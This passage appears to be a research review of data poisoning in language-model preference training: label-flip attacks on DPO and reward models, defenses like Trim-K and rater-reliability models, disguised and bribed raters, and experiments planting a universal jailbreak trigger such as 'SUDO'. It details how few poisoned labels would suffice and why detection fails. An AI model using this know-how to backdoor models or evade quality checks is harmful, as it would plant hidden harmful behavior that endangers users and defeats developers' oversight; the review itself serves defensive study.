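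The share of honest data that conflicts with the attacker's target matters more. Almost every honest pair conflicts with an attempt to reverse the model's behavior across the board, but few may conflict with an attempt to change its advice on one rare subject, provided the features distinguish that subject from the rest.

Having enough flips doesn't guarantee that a suitable set exists. Each flip is like an arrow with a fixed length and direction, and the attacker has to choose arrows that reach one particular point when laid end to end. Fifty pairs allow about $10^{15}$ combinations of flips. If answers had only one feature, this would be the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Subset-sum is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give quick solutions to a huge class of other problems for which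 most mathematicians think no quick method exists.

NP-hardness should give developers little reassurance, because it concerns the worst cases and an attacker can settle for an approximate solution. Yang and colleagues tested a greedy search, which repeatedly takes the flip that best matches the remaining gap to the target, and a slower method based on lattices. On 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset derived from Reddit, both methods found all seven flips of a planted attack, and the greedy search took 0.00014 seconds. However, the experimenters had chosen the seven flips first and worked out the target from them, so a solution had to exist. A real attacker starts with a target and may find that no set of flips reaches it.

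Some budgets are provably too small. No set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest shift and $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). In the example above, $B$ is at most 0.2. At $\mu = 1$ the minimum is again 50 flips, and at $\mu = 0$ it is 2,500. Yang and colleagues measured a $\mu$ of 0.807 in a random set of 401 SHP pairs and 0.263 in a set they had selected for variety. Those values would raise the minimum in the example to 56 and 97.

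Varied data is harder to attack, at least by this measure. But $\mu$ depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so one near-duplicate brings the minimum back to about 50. Developers also have to check the condition separately for every target they worry about, and an attacker may still be unable to reach a target that fails the check.

### Injected pairs and cheaper flips

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an attacker who adds pairs instead of flipping labels. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of pairs the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

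This can make flipping look much easier, but the minimum number of flips still grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data of the same kind. One flipped label does have more effect than one injected label, because it removes an honest label as well as adding a dishonest one. But injection lets the attacker write prompts that no honest pair resembles. If a secret trigger appears in no honest pair, the honest data may do little to counteract whatever the attacker ties to it. Proportional growth therefore applies to overriding what honest pairs teach, and may not apply to planting a trigger.

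An attacker who has a working set of flips can sometimes get the same result with fewer. Suppose a reward model uses one feature, and in three pairs the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one on that feature by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the largest pair changes the total of these differences by as much as flipping the two smaller ones, so it produces the same reward model with one flip instead of two.

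Kusaka and colleagues generalize this to a reward model that scores answers with a weighted sum of $n$ fixed features. Let $\Phi$ be a table with one column of feature differences for each of the $N$ pairs. Let $p_0$ list the share of raters who prefer the first answer in each pair, and let $p_A$ list the shares after some existing attack. The trained reward model depends on the labels only through $n$ totals, $\Phi p$. When there are more pairs than features, many patterns of labels give the same totals, and the attacker can look for the cheapest one:

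$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\delta = \Phi(p_A - p_0),\qquad 0 \le p_0+\delta \le 1$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the shares and $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is its total size. Unlike the subset problem above, this one allows fractional changes, so ordinary linear programming solves it quickly. The attacker must then round the answer to whole labels, which introduces some error, but less when several raters label each pair.

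Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on an earlier attack, RLHFPoison, which makes a model write longer answers by flipping 5% of the labels. On Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs, their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the language model. On a dataset of 73,907 pairs, it needed 8% to 13% fewer. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training pairs. This fits their proof that, with fixed features, adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given reward function and may increase it.

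The attack with fewer flips didn't always work as well as the original. On the Anthropic dataset, the original attack made answers from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini 55% longer on average, and the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer. With Llama-2-13b on the mid-sized dataset, the version with fewer flips had the larger effect, 37% against 25%. The proof that the two attacks give equal results assumes that the features stay fixed, but in these tests DPO trained the entire language model. Still, the number of flips in a published attack may not be the fewest that would work.

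### Losses built for random noise

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt DPO to random flips. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss for the label as recorded, $\ell(-z)$ is the loss for the opposite label, and $q$ is the flip rate, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(z) - q\,\ell(-z)}{1-2q}$$

Averaged over random flips, this corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the honest label. But the correction also magnifies each flip's gradient shift from $\beta v$ to $\beta v/(1-2q)$, which is 2.5 times as much at a flip rate of 30%. Random flips shift the gradient in many directions, so the magnified errors largely cancel, whereas an attacker can choose flips whose shifts add up.

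Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured the difference in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 SHP pairs and flipped 30% of the labels, a rate they chose as a severe test, not as an estimate of real attacks. They flipped labels at random in one condition and flipped the pairs with the largest possible gradient shifts in another. In a targeted condition, the greedy search chose flips that would push the weights in the opposite direction from the one learned from the honest data.

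The outcome measure was the KL divergence from a policy trained with ordinary DPO on the honest labels, calculated over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Both conditions reversed 48,000 labels, but ordinary DPO ended at a divergence of 0.041 under random flips and 0.289 under targeted ones. The loss designed for random noise reduced the divergence to 0.010 under random flips but raised it to 1.079 under targeted ones. A developer who mistakes an attack for random labeling errors could therefore make the damage much worse by using that loss.

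### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues propose a defense called Trim-K, which removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without trying to identify the flipped labels. Each pair's score, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the size of the shift that flipping its label would cause. Flipping a label reverses the direction of $v_i$ but doesn't change its length, so an attacker can't change the ranking by flipping labels. $K$ must be at least as large as the number of flips.

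Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The pair at rank $r$ receives the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, so the highest-ranked pair counts least. A small $\tau$ nearly removes the top $K$ pairs, while a large one makes the method close to ordinary DPO.

For Trim-K, the gradient on the attacked data differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on honest data by at most

$$C + \frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad C \le \frac{K\,s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}$$

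Here $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score, and the loss is now an average over $N$ pairs. The term $C$ is how far the gradient moves because the defender discards clean pairs. The other term accounts for the flipped labels that the trimming misses.

With no defense, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$. The upper limit on $C$ already includes that quantity, so Trim-K's explicit guarantee is never better than the guarantee with no defense. Trim-K can help only when the actual value of $C$ is well below its limit, which happens when the remaining pairs have roughly the same effect on training as the discarded ones. Yang and colleagues say that the bounds don't rank the defenses, so the case for trimming depends on the experiments.

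They also tested versions with a penalty that pulls the weights toward their initial values. The table gives the KL divergence from the honestly trained policy, where lower is better.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Largest-shift flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
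| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Loss for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did very well against the largest-shift flips because the attack and the defense ranked pairs by the same score, so trimming removed every flipped pair. The remaining 0.018 comes from the data lost to trimming. When the defender wrongly prepared for 48,000 flips on honest data, Trim-K reached the same figure and Soft-Trim-K reached 0.007.

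The targeted attack is the harder test. Only 42% of its flips fell among the pairs that Trim-K removed, and trimming alone left the policy further from the honest one than no defense did. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118. The scores do help, since removing the same number of pairs at random gave worse results in all ten trials, but the gain from trimming is modest given that it discards 30% of the data.

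### What happens when the assumptions fail

A flipped label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount only when the policy is log-linear. In a neural network whose features change during training, the size and direction of the shift also change. An attacker can calculate the shifts at the target but can't be sure that training will lead there, because the loss may have several low points. A similar theorem holds for a reward model with fixed features, but PPO must then train a policy on that model's scores. The policies in the SHP experiments only assigned probabilities to existing answers, so a divergence of 0.289 can't be converted into a rate of harmful replies.

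The attacker in these papers also knows far more than most raters do. They can see every pair, every honest label and, for Yang and colleagues' attack, the features, and can flip any labels they like. A vendor that delivers the whole dataset, or an employee with access to the label store, might come close, but a contractor sees only one batch. The lower bounds still apply to the contractor, because knowing less can't reduce the number of flips required, but the results on how easily an attacker can find a good set of labels to flip do not.

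All the theorems treat the dataset as fixed. Some developers collect comparisons in rounds, using answers from the latest version of the model. A flip in an early round can then affect which answers raters see later, and the bounds don't account for this.

The defender has to know $K$. Yang and colleagues tested cases where the attacker flipped 20% of the labels and the defender assumed anything from 0% to 32%. The versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO throughout, even at an assumed 0%, where the penalty is the only defense. They chose $K$ by comparing each result with the honestly trained policy, which a real defender wouldn't have. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least 20%, so in most cases the value that worked best was below the true share and came with no guarantee.

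The developer can't infer $K$ from disagreement among raters either, because honest raters disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. A limit on each rater's share of the dataset is a better starting point. If no rater can label more than 1% of the pairs and the developer wants to withstand three raters working together, $K$ is 3% of the dataset.

At budgets that small, the defense may do more harm than the attack. In tests on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the greedy attack flipped 5% of the labels. Versions with the penalty ended up further from the honest policy than undefended DPO every time, at 0.030 against 0.015 on SHP. But that attack was trying to reverse the whole policy, and its flips left nearly 70% of the pull toward the honest policy in place. An attack with a narrower goal might need far fewer flips, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

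## What theory says about telling malicious raters from careless ones

Trim-K limits the effect of flipped labels without identifying who flipped them. A developer can also estimate how reliable each rater is, then discount or remove the unreliable ones. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as labeling images. Their methods work well on raters who guess or who get nearly everything wrong, but much less well on a malicious rater who answers honestly most of the time.

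### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote treats all raters as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates how reliable each rater is. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, call it one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing.

The model gives every rater a table of error probabilities, known as a confusion matrix. With two possible answers, A and B, the table comes down to two numbers. For rater $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the probability of saying A when A is right, and $\beta_j$ is the probability of saying B when B is right. If A is right on a share $p$ of all items, the odds that A is right on one particular item are

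$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;\prod_{j\,\text{said A}}\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\beta_j}\;\prod_{j\,\text{said B}}\frac{1-\alpha_j}{\beta_j}$$

Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the model has to estimate them together with the tables. It can start with the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer. It then estimates each rater's table from the provisional answers, recomputes the answers with the formula above, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the current probabilities that A is right on three items are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and a rater said A, A and B. The new estimate of that rater's $\alpha$ is $(0.9+0.8)/(0.9+0.8+0.2)$, or about 0.89. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization. It always converges, but not necessarily to the best solution.

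The formula treats guessing very differently from constant flipping. The table assumes that A and B are equally likely to be right and that each rater is equally accurate on both.

| Share of labels that are right | Effect on the odds of A when the rater says A | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Multiplied by 9 | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | No change | 0 bits |
| 10% | Divided by 9 | 0.53 bits |

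A label from a rater who guesses at random doesn't change the odds. Neither does a label from a rater who always clicks the first answer, since $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ also multiply the odds by 1. But when a rater who is right only 10% of the time says A, B is right with 90% probability. Once the model has identified this rater, it effectively reverses their labels and gets as much information from them as from a rater who is right 90% of the time.

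The model can identify flippers only by comparing them with other raters. If everyone's answers were reversed, the data would fit equally well with A and B swapped, so if most raters were flippers, the honest raters would look like the flippers. Starting from the majority vote resolves this ambiguity by treating the majority as honest.

A very low score can be some evidence of a rater's motive. Less effort moves a rater's score toward 50%, not below it, so carelessness alone doesn't explain a score near 10%. The rater may be sabotaging the labels or may have misread the instructions.

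### Why selective attackers keep a good score

An attacker who knows about the model has no reason to flip every label and can lie about just one subject. Dawid and Skene assume that a rater's chance of error depends only on the right answer, not on the item's subject or anything else about it. Lying about one subject violates that assumption, and the model's table of error rates can't record the difference between subjects.

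Suppose honest raters are right on 84% of pairs, in line with the earlier estimate from 73% agreement. An attacker labels 1,000 pairs and reverses their honest judgment on 20 of them, all about one medicine. Their expected accuracy falls from 84% to 82.6%. The model weights each label by the logarithm of its effect on the odds, so the weight of the attacker's labels falls from 1.66 to 1.56. The attacker therefore keeps 94% of an honest rater's influence, including on the 20 reversed pairs.

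A careless rater who guesses on 40 of the 1,000 pairs would get the same score as a malicious rater who reverses 20. A random guess matches the rater's honest judgment half the time, so guessing on any share of the pairs lowers accuracy as much as reversing half that share. The same is true of agreement with other raters. A quality team that looks only at an overall score therefore cannot tell the two raters apart, however many labels it checks.

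The team has to look at where the errors fall. A saboteur's errors may cluster on one subject, but so may the errors of a careless rater who guesses on technical questions.

### How many labels a quality team has to check

Noticing that a rater is unusual at all can take a lot of data. Suppose the team compares a random sample of one rater's labels with an honest rater's labels on the same pairs. It knows that honest raters agree 73% of the time, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a problem while wrongly flagging 5% of honest raters. If the rater's behavior lowers agreement by $\Delta$, the standard approximation for a two-sided test of one proportion gives

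$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27}{\Delta^2}$$

| Behavior | Expected agreement | Drop | Checked labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on 30% of pairs | 66.1% | 6.9 points | About 325 |
| Reverses a random 5% | 70.7% | 2.3 points | About 2,900 |
| Reverses a random 1% | 72.5% | 0.46 points | About 73,000 |

The number of checks needed grows with the inverse square of the drop in agreement, so an attacker who reverses a fifth as many labels takes 25 times as many checks to detect. A one-sided test, which looks only for low agreement, would need about a fifth fewer checks. Gold questions as hard as ordinary pairs would also need fewer, about 100, 920 and 23,000, because an answer key doesn't add another rater's errors.

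About 20 workers produced 80% of the data in Anthropic's early project. If that share held for the public dataset of 160,800 pairs, these workers labeled about 6,400 pairs each on average. Checking all of a worker's labels against another rater's would probably reveal someone who reversed 5% of them, but not someone who reversed 1%.

The calculation also assumes that all honest raters have the same underlying agreement rate, which makes detection look easier than it is. If honest raters range from 70% to 76% because some hold less common opinions, the quality team could not distinguish a half-point drop from that normal variation, however many labels it checked. The test would also flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest raters, half of them for low agreement. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but require more checks.

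An attacker who concentrates on one subject is much easier to catch if the team knows which subject to check. If a rater reverses every label on that subject, agreement drops from 73% to 27%, and about ten checked labels are enough to detect the attack. A team that tests 100 subjects separately needs a stricter threshold and about 20 labels on each. It also has to divide the data in a way that isolates the attacker's subject. If the attacker reverses labels only on pairs that nobody checks, the checked labels will all be honest, and no number of them will reveal the attack.

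### Attackers who build up a good score

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, simulated malicious workers who exploit the Dawid–Skene model. These workers agree with everyone else on items where the honest majority is too large to overturn, which earns them a high reliability score. They then use that score to sway items where the honest vote is close. The attack software searches for the set of malicious answers that maximizes a combination of how many of the model's final answers change and how reliable the malicious accounts appear.

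Reliability weighting can help an attacker who copies the consensus on safe items, because the attacker avoids the mistakes that honest people make and may end up with a better score than theirs. If the model estimates that two disguised attackers are right 95% of the time and three honest workers are right 84% of the time, the attackers' combined vote outweighs that of the honest workers.

Miao and colleagues added such workers to three existing datasets. In one, people had judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the model's answer changed on nearly half of the 2,134 photographs. Two malicious workers, with 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the answers. Workers who contradicted the apparent right answer every time received very low reliability scores and achieved little.

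On a dataset of 1,000 tweets, the same attack changed at most about 2% of the answers. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, while each photograph had only about eight, so malicious labels had less influence on the tweets. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because a third dataset had only three per item and the attack changed fewer answers there than on the smile photographs. Genuine smiles are probably hard to judge, so more of the votes would be close enough for the attack to change the result. These figures count changed answers, some of which may have been wrong before the attack.

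The attacker in the main experiments could see every honest label, which few contractors could do. Miao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the honest labels on only some of the items. These attackers changed fewer answers than the one who saw every label, but even those who knew only 30% of the labels did better than workers who guessed or always contradicted the consensus.

An attacker can distort a rating on a numerical scale further than a choice between two answers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a dataset in which 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 documents from −100 to 100. They combined the ratings with CRH, a method that gives more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the combined result. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69.

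Fang and colleagues propose two defenses and report that both reduced the errors substantially. One divides an item's raters into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. With ten raters in five groups, two malicious raters can corrupt at most two groups, so they can't move the median outside the range of the honest groups' averages. The other defense estimates how strongly each rater influences the result and removes suspicious raters. In preference data, these could include honest raters who disagree with the others.

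### What a developer can guarantee, and on what terms

Most guarantees require an honest majority of raters. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a requester who judges a few items personally does not need one.

They also explain why those judgments are necessary. Suppose a third of the raters are reliable. An adversary could create a second group of the same size that behaves like the first but shuffles the items, so that wherever honest raters praise item 3, the impostors praise item 7. Both groups are equally consistent, so the requester can't tell from the ratings alone which one is honest and has to compare them with their own opinion of items 3 and 7.

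The algorithm builds on this idea. Reliable raters roughly agree, so if they make up a share $\alpha$ of the crowd, they form a cluster of that size. At most $1/\alpha$ clusters can be that large, and the requester can check each against a few of their own ratings. Two raters seldom rate the same items, so the algorithm cannot compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by looking for a few patterns that explain the ratings it has.

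The theorem concerns a requester who wants the best share $\beta$ of the items. With 99% probability, the selected items have an average quality at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible selection, where quality runs from 0 to 1. Up to constant factors, this requires

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per rater}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{ratings by the requester}$$

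The reliable raters must make independent errors and roughly share the requester's ranking. The others can collude and can know how the reliable raters behave.

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the requester doesn't grow with the size of the crowd, but the number per rater is very large. If 30% of raters are reliable and the requester wants the best half of the items with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 740,000 ratings for each rater and 840 for the requester, before constants are included. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary. As it stands, the theorem proves that a reliable minority can be enough, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure.

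The guarantee also covers only average quality. Even with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a selection of 100,000 items could include 1,000 worthless ones. That may be acceptable for cleaning a large dataset, but the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who needs only a few hundred examples.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, assume that honest raters follow the Dawid–Skene model but that adversaries need not. They start from a table of how often each pair of raters agrees. The honest raters' columns in this table follow at most $K^2$ basic patterns, where $K$ is the number of possible answers, and their algorithm separates raters who fit such a structure from the rest. With two possible answers, five sufficiently different honest raters would in principle be enough, however many adversaries there are. To tell which group is honest, the algorithm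 also needs either one trusted rater or an assumption that most raters are honest.

In simulations with 60 raters, the method almost perfectly identified adversaries who told the truth on some items and gave an agreed wrong answer on the others. It did worse when the adversaries also imitated honest people's ordinary mistakes. When 30% of the raters behaved this way and corrupted only a small share of the items, the algorithm put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. The method has no proven guarantee. It also assumes that adversaries don't react to honest raters' answers, so it doesn't cover the attackers that Miao and colleagues simulated.

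Traganitis and Giannakis describe the method in *Identifying unreliable and adversarial workers in crowdsourced labeling tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) as a penalty-based way to detect adversaries when there are two possible answers. Like two later methods in their summary, it assumes that more than half of the raters are honest.

Even when most raters are honest, colluders can hold the majority on some items. If 10% of raters collude and each pair goes to three raters at random, colluders hold the majority on 2.8% of pairs. If 30% collude, they hold it on 21.6%. They would control more pairs if they could choose which ones to label.

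Colluders who agree on their wrong answers make identical mistakes, which careless raters who guess independently rarely do. This pattern can be hard to detect, though. If two colluders give the same wrong answers on 5% of pairs and otherwise behave like honest raters, they agree with each other 74.35% of the time instead of 73%. By the formula above, a quality team would need about 8,500 pairs labeled by both to detect the difference. The pattern doesn't appear at all if the colluders never label the same pair, and they have no need to overlap when each pair gets only one label.

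### Reliability estimates in language-model training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene approach to preference pairs. Their method, RGPO, allows three answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, infers the most probable answer for each pair, and discards the inferred ties. During training, for example with DPO, it gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

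In tests on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 46.6% with RGPO and 43.7% with ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RGPO lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, although the other two measures improved slightly. RGPO classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally, so part of what it does is remove contested pairs.

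Huang and colleagues mention that some raters may supply adversarial labels, but they didn't add any malicious raters to their experiments, which contain only the disagreement already present in the data. The simulated attacks on Dawid–Skene suggest that a disguised attacker would receive a high reliability score, and RGPO would then give more weight to pairs on which several such attackers agreed. How much this would change a language model remains untested.

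Even without an attack, its scores are weak evidence of motive. Most of the MultiPref raters who scored below 0.4 had labeled very few pairs, so the method had too little data to judge them. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a rater's identity. This may capture useful patterns, but a quality team couldn't use it to find a particular person.

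### Strategic raters and the limits of payment

Strategic raters don't want to sabotage the model, but they exaggerate to get one they like better. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two possible answers:

| | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater | 0.5 | 0 |

If both raters are truthful, a method that maximizes their average satisfaction chooses A. But suppose only A has a feature that the second rater alone values, and the first rater falsely claims to dislike that feature. The first rater's reported value for A drops to zero, so the method chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

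A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. The worst-case limit on such methods, described earlier, follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can make everybody else unhappy, and choosing between two options fails when nobody likes either.

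Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions and accepting a slightly weaker guarantee. Their method estimates how much weight each rater places on each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on brevity are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the fourth rater exaggerates by reporting 4, the average rises from 0.3 to 1.02, but the median stays at 0.3. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data.

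With $d$ features, $k$ raters and $n$ pairs per rater, the most that one rater can gain by lying is, up to constants and logarithms, $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$. The number $\kappa$ is smaller when the rater's pairs cover the model's possible behaviors well. The loss in policy quality is at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the data covers the best policy. The first term arises because the median can differ from the average, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The second grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to label four times as many pairs. Even when all raters want the same thing, the bound is about $k$ times as large as for a single rater.

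The method also requires the policy to be able to set every feature independently of the others. This is hard to satisfy with language, since a very short answer can't also be very thorough.

Strategyproofness removes the reason to exaggerate, but a rater who sincerely wants the model to give dangerous advice can still report that preference truthfully. The guarantee also covers one rater acting alone, not a group that coordinates. The median still limits what a minority can do, because a minority can't move any feature's weight outside the range that honest raters report. But this limit applies only to the listed features, and a secret trigger may not correspond to any of them.

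Other researchers have designed payment rules that reward truthful feedback, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. Such rules have a further weakness if somebody outside the system rewards the rater. Suppose honest work earns a contractor an expected $w_h$ and dishonest work earns $w_m$. An outside reward $b$ makes dishonesty worthwhile when

$$b > w_h - w_m$$

The right side can't be larger than what the contractor stands to lose. If they expect to earn another \$2,000 from the project, an offer of \$5,000 outweighs any penalty the vendor can impose by withholding pay. The right side also depends on the chance of detection. A rater who reverses 20 labels in 1,000 will probably pass the checks and receive almost full pay, so even a small bribe could be enough. The vendor could ask for a deposit, but few contractors would risk thousands of dollars on a task where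 honest people often disagree.

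## Experiments that plant a universal jailbreak trigger

Someone who bribes a rater might have an especially ambitious goal, such as planting a universal jailbreak trigger, a secret word or phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind, including kinds absent from the poisoned data. Without the trigger, the model refuses as usual. Several research groups have tested this kind of attack.

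### The first attack

Rando and Tramèr introduced the attack. They imagine the attacker as a rater in a project like Anthropic's, where the same person writes the prompt and compares two answers to it. The attacker writes harmful requests that end with the trigger and always chooses the more harmful answer. The attacker can't write the answers, which come from the developer's model.

Collecting new ratings would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by altering the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, which contains 42,537 pairs. They chose pairs at random, added the word "SUDO" to the end of each chosen prompt, and reversed the label. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the result, first with supervised fine-tuning, then as reward models, and finally with PPO.

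The table shows how often the reward models gave the higher score to the answer the original rater preferred, normally the safer one.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
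| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model that ignored safety would be right on about half the pairs. The clean 7B model is right on 73%, so a model that reversed all its judgments would be right on about 27%. Poisoning 212 pairs was therefore enough to remove the 7B model's preference for safer answers and give it a slight preference for harmful ones. Reversing its judgments nearly completely required poisoning 4% or 5% of the data. More heavily poisoned models also preferred harmful answers by wider margins.

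The choice of trigger made little difference. Six other strings, including a single character and a run of question marks, gave similar results.

### Why the attack weakens before it reaches the language model

To test the finished language models, Rando and Tramèr gave each one 224 prompts with and without the trigger. They scored the replies with a reward model trained on unpoisoned data, and hid the trigger from it so that only the replies could affect the score. After one pass of PPO, the trigger worked at 5% poisoning in both model sizes and more strongly at 10%. At lower rates it did not reliably produce harmful replies, even though the reward models were already badly corrupted.

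Several things probably contribute to this gap. PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only after the language model has written one, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. The reward model's preference for harmful answers is also slight at that rate, and the penalty on drift keeps the language model close to its starting point. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a method that works despite frequent disagreement among honest raters may also tolerate some dishonest labels.

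With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack worked after a second pass of PPO, though less strongly than with 5% poisoned and one pass. If each pass used every prompt once, the language model was trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts in the 3% run and 2,127 in the 5% run. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. However, the 7B reward model was also less corrupted at 3% than at 5%, which could by itself explain the weaker attack.

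The attack also worked at 3% when all the poisoned prompts were about murder. The resulting language model gave harmful answers mainly on that subject, but the matching reward model was wrong much more broadly, with 30.2% accuracy on triggered prompts from the general test set. The language model seems to need training with the trigger on a range of subjects before the trigger becomes universal.

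The published sample replies illustrate these thresholds. One prompt asks whether to run over a person who is standing in front of a car and won't move. With the trigger, the 4% models still refused or asked the user to repeat the question. At 5%, the 13B model approved, while the 7B model rambled about the situation without giving advice. At 10%, both approved. Rando and Tramèr report scores, not the percentage of requests that each model complied with, so the 5% threshold marks where the scores clearly separate and doesn't mean that the trigger worked every time.

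### Whether the trigger needs PPO to become universal

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. The trigger did not carry over to new prompts and subjects at either 5% or 10% poisoning. They conclude that PPO makes the trigger generalize. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate particular answers to particular prompts. A reward model can learn a more general rule, that the trigger reverses which answer is better, and PPO applies this rule to whatever the language model writes.

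This explanation fits their data, but later work shows that supervised fine-tuning can create a universal trigger too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced refusals with fully harmful answers in about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in a training set of 24,500. With the trigger, the models then complied with more than 90% of harmful questions not seen in training.

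The difference may arise because the "more harmful" answer in Anthropic's data is sometimes only a little worse than the other, so imitating it doesn't teach the model a clear habit of compliance. An attacker who can write the answers, such as a vendor but not an ordinary rater, could make every example a clear case of compliance.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

On ordinary data, the poisoned 7B reward model was right about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the clean model. The finished language models also remained about as harmless as before on prompts without the secret trigger word. An ordinary test set doesn't contain that word, so a developer would see nothing wrong in the results.

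Searching the training data for harmful content doesn't help much either, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse them. A search for odd words that recur in one rater's prompts would easily find "SUDO", but Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary-sounding sentence as their trigger, which would be harder to spot.

### How many raters 5% would take

A poisoning rate of 5% is about 2,100 pairs in this dataset. The most prolific workers in Anthropic's early project supplied an average of 4% of the data each, so two of them could have reached 5% by poisoning a little under two-thirds of their work. If the developer capped each rater at 1% of the data, the attack would take five raters who poisoned everything they submitted.

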